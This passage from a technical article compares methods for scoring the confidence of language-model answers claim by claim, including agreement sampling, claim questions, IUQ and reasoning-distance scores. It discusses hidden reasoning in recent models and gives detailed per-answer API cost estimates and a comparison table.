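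In a second comparison, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues tested ordinary agreement among eight replies against a combination of the distance score from four replies, stated confidence, and a judge model's estimate of whether the right answer was within reach. Across six model-test pairs, which included a third benchmark, the median AUROC was 0.78 for the combination and 0.71 for agreement. The two methods had similar costs once the judge and the embeddings were counted. In a larger set of 18 tests, the distance score added independent information in 16, while stated confidence did so in only six.

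The method needs labelled questions to fit the slope and the weights of the combination. The science results for Gemini are also weak evidence, because the main analysis covered only 117 of the 198 questions. It excluded questions for which a program couldn't reduce every reply to a short answer.

Using the method on a biography would require a list of rival answers for each claim, such as 1951, 1954 and 1949 for the year Varnholt joined the survey. The embeddings of these answers could be almost identical. The reasoning might also mention the year only once, near the beginning, and end by discussing the order of the paragraphs, so the second-to-last window would contain nothing about the year.

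### When the reasoning is hidden

Most of the newest models don't provide the text this method needs. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 never returns its raw reasoning. It returns no reasoning text by default, but users can request a summary. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes the same default, with reasoning blocks whose text field is empty. OpenAI offers summaries for GPT-5.2.

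A summary is a poor substitute for the original because thirty words of it might cover several pages, and its second-to-last window may not come from the point just before the model settled on an answer. Summaries might still contain useful evidence, such as a mention of hesitation over a date, but a score based on that evidence would be a different score and would need its own test.

Users can also ask for reasoning in the visible reply. If a model always reasons first, it may settle on an answer before it begins the visible explanation, so the explanation may not lead to the answer in the same way. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 don't allow users to turn reasoning off, and Google Cloud's list of reasoning settings for Gemini 4 Argon starts at "low". Prompts that try to extract the hidden reasoning may also fail, since Anthropic has a refusal category for Fable 5 called "reasoning_extraction".

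Hidden reasoning doesn't affect methods that use only finished text, but users still pay for it on every request, and some methods send hundreds of requests.

### What one answer costs

Suppose a user has an answer of 700 tokens with 25 claims and wants a confidence score for each claim. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so the answer itself costs about $0.014 before reasoning. The estimates below use Opus 5.5 for every step and make these assumptions:

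- The original prompt has 50 tokens, a claim or question has 20, a short answer has 10, and a score or verdict has 4.
- Instructions add between 30 and 200 tokens to each request.
- Every comparison or rating of a short answer is a separate request, except that the later rating covers all 25 claims at once.
- Agreement uses ten more answers, which gives $10 \times 25 = 250$ comparisons.
- For claim questions, the model writes six questions per claim and answers each three times, as in the method by Farquhar and colleagues. That makes 450 short answers. A classifier on the user's own computer groups them at no API cost.
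- IUQ uses four more answers, 100 comparisons, three questions per claim, 225 short answers and 225 ratings of how far those answers conflict with the text. It scores only the original answer's claims.

Reasoning tokens have their own column because their number is hard to predict. Anthropic bills them as output and has reported them separately since May. A request that uses 200 reasoning tokens costs an extra $0.004.

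| Step or method | Requests | Input tokens | Visible output tokens | Cost before reasoning | Cost of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting the claims | 1 | 900 | 500 | $0.014 | $0.004 |
| Stated confidence in the answer | 0 | 100 | 100 | $0.002 | – |
| Later rating | 1 | 700 | 100 | $0.005 | $0.004 |
| Agreement with ten answers | 260 | 200,500 | 8,000 | $0.96 | $1.04 |
| Claim questions | 475 | 202,500 | 7,500 | $0.96 | $1.90 |
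| IUQ | 579 | 215,200 | 7,850 | $1.02 | $2.32 |

Every method except stated confidence in the answer also needs the first row. The zero for stated confidence assumes that the user asks for the numbers in the original prompt and that this doesn't lengthen the reasoning.

Before reasoning, agreement costs about 68 times as much as the original answer. Writing the ten extra answers accounts for only $0.14 of the $0.96. The rest pays for comparisons, mainly because the model has to read a 700-token biography 250 times. There are several ways to reduce this:

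- Running an entailment classifier locally removes the API cost of comparing and leaves the $0.14.
- Checking all 25 claims against one biography in a single request reduces the number of comparison requests to ten and the total cost to about $0.21. The model might judge less carefully when it has many claims to check at once.
- Using a cheaper model for the 250 comparisons also helps. At Google's prices for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, they would cost about $0.06.
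- Using five extra answers instead of ten halves the cost, and Bouchard and colleagues found that going beyond five added very little.

Asking for all ten answers in one request saves almost no money. According to OpenAI's API reference, one setting returns up to 128 replies to a prompt, but OpenAI charges for every token in them. Gemini 3 models don't support the equivalent setting.

These estimates are easy to convert to other models because many providers charge five times as much for output as for input. GPT-6 Astra, at $10 and $50 per million tokens, costs 2.5 times as much as Opus 5.5. Gemini 3.6 Flash, at $1.50 and $7.50, costs three eighths as much as Opus 5.5. These ratios are approximate because token counts differ between models. For example, Claude models since Opus 4.7 produce about 30% more tokens for the same text than earlier ones.

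Even IUQ is cheap compared with human checking. It costs about $3.35 per answer, including reasoning and claim extraction, while a person would need just over two hours to check the same answer at the *HalluHard* rate of five minutes per claim. For 10,000 such answers a month, however, IUQ would cost about $33,500, compared with about $260 for a later rating.

### Which methods remain possible

The next table lists the main options for scoring a long answer. Request counts are for the 25-claim example and include extracting the claims where necessary. The last column covers only what is needed to produce a score. Setting a reliable threshold or correcting calibration also requires some checked claims with any of these methods.

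| Method | Access needed | Extra API requests | Unit scored | Labelled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence in the answer | Text | 0 | Sentence or claim | No |
| Later rating | Text | 2 | Claim | No |
| Agreement with ten answers | Text, with replies that vary | 11 with a local classifier, 261 without | Claim | No |
| Claim questions | Text, with replies that vary | 476 | Claim | No |
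| IUQ | Text, with replies that vary | 580 | Claim | No |
| Separate LoVEC tagger | Text, plus an open model the user runs | 0 | Sentence | Only to train the tagger |
| Predictor that combines other scores | Text | As many as those scores need | Whole answer (tested on short ones) | Yes |
| Conformal filter | Text | 1 to rewrite the answer, plus those for claim scores | Whole filtered answer | Yes |
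| Distance from reasoning to options | Readable reasoning | 4 replies and their embeddings | One multiple-choice answer | Yes |
| Claim-conditioned probability | Token probabilities, including alternatives | 1 | Claim | No |
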